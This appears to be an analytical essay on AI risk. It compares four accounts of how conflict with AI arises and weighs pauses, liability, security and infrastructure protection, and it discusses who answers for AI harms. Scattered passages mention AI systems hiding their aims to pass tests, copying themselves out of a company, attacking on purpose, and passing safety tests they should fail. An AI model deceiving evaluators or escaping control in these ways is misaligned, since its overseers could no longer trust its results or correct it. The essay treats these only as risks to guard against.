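The four accounts of where conflict comes from lead to different precautions, and each has a weakness that another account exposes.

| Account | Precautions it favours | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile AI | Limits on development, alignment research, close monitoring of models | An obedient AI can still serve a criminal or a dictator |
| Misuse | Restricted access, protection against theft, stronger defences for likely targets | Vetting users doesn't stop an AI that attacks unprompted |
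| Design failure | Engineering standards, testing, liability | An AI that hides its aims can pass the tests |
| Self-defence | Promises to AI systems, trade or legal rights | A hostile AI could use what it gains against people |

Limits on development are the most ambitious of these. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that avoiding extinction requires every relevant company and government to take part. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show why one country or company might achieve less by acting alone. In the model's main version, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if everyone races, 29% if only the leader pauses to work on safety, and 6.7% if everyone keeps to a two-year pause. These figures follow from the model's pessimistic assumptions and are not evidence that racing is that dangerous.

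Researchers also have to use a pause to make AI safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats loss of control as a hazard, a chance per month that adds up over time. A total hazard H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H), so the model's starting example, a 75% chance of catastrophe, corresponds to an H of about 1.39. Part of the danger comes from each step up in capability, however long the step takes. Slowing down only postpones that part unless researchers use the time to make the steps safer. Halving the total hazard would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 50%, and halving it again would cut it to about 29%.

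Agreeing to slow AI development is politically difficult. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing everyone down together, but did not ask for an immediate pause. President Trump has rejected a slowdown because he wants to stay ahead of China. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks an agreement could be harder to reach than the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

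Enforcement could also be dangerous. When the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause at a conference in November, the entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban on training AI would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). A narrow limit on the largest data centres would need much less surveillance than a ban on all training, but Hodak's objection is still serious. A government with the power to inspect every computer could misuse that power, so a precaution against hostile AI might add to the danger that the misuse account describes.

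Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, suits design failures best. A developer that must pay for a deleted database has a reason to prevent the deletion. But a company worth $1 trillion can't pay for $10 trillion of damage, and after an AI takeover there might be no court to make it pay. Safety standards that apply before release don't depend on a company's wealth or on courts surviving the harm. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans supported independent standards even if they slow development.

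### Precautions that help whatever the cause

Some precautions, such as better security at AI companies, help under several of these accounts, so people can act before settling which one is right. Christiano thinks developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he expects to take months and perhaps as long as a year. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Stolen models would help criminals, and theft would also make it harder to slow down later for safety, because a rival could take the methods and race ahead. Some of the same protections would stop an AI from copying itself out of the company.

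Protecting power grids, water supplies and banks helps in even more situations. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it. A power company that can still run its grid by hand is better off whether the AI software fails, a criminal hacks it or an agent attacks it. Separate backups, narrow permissions and a log that the agent can't edit also help in all three cases. None of these would stop a superintelligence that already controlled everything else, but they might stop weaker systems from gaining that much control.

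Other precautions reduce one risk but can increase another. Giving AI systems property might prevent a war of self-defence, but it could also fund a war started by a hostile AI. Deleting every model that behaves suspiciously would remove some dangerous systems but give the rest a reason to hide their goals. These precautions need stronger evidence about which account is right than keeping a backup does.

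### Who answers for what an AI does?

Planning for hostility can draw attention away from harm that is already happening. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, about double the 2022 figure. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The Quinnipiac poll suggests that people can worry about criminals and rogue agents at once, but budgets and lawmakers' time are limited.

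Talk of a hostile machine can also shift blame from the people who made it. A company whose agent breaks into a hospital's records could say that the AI "went rogue", as if the company were not responsible for it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor object to treating AI as something like a separate species.

Even if an AI is hostile, its makers can still be at fault. A guard dog's owner is responsible when it bites the postman, even though the dog meant to bite and the owner didn't want it to. Developers choose the training, companies choose what an agent can reach, and users choose what to ask for. Each should answer for the part they could have controlled. Most of the causes OpenAI identified for the Hugging Face attack were its own decisions, although its agents had acted on purpose.

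If the general danger was well known, a developer's claim that nobody could have predicted the particular attack is a weak defence against a charge of carelessness, though a fair one against a charge of intending it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10–25%, so companies can hardly say they were unaware of the possibility. The 272 experts placed most of the responsibility on leading developers and those who govern AI, and saw users and the public as among the most vulnerable. That division protects people only if those responsible have enough reason to act. Legal rights for AI could weaken that reason, for example if a company could transfer risky work, and the duty to pay for any damage, to an AI that owned very little.

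Assuming that AI has no hostile aims is also risky. A company that assumes this might treat each deception as an isolated bug, fix only the example it found, and let the model help grade its own safety tests. This saves some money if the company is right, but if it is wrong, the model may keep passing tests it should fail. Having people or a separate system check the results would cost some money, but the company could do it without first deciding whether the model is hostile.
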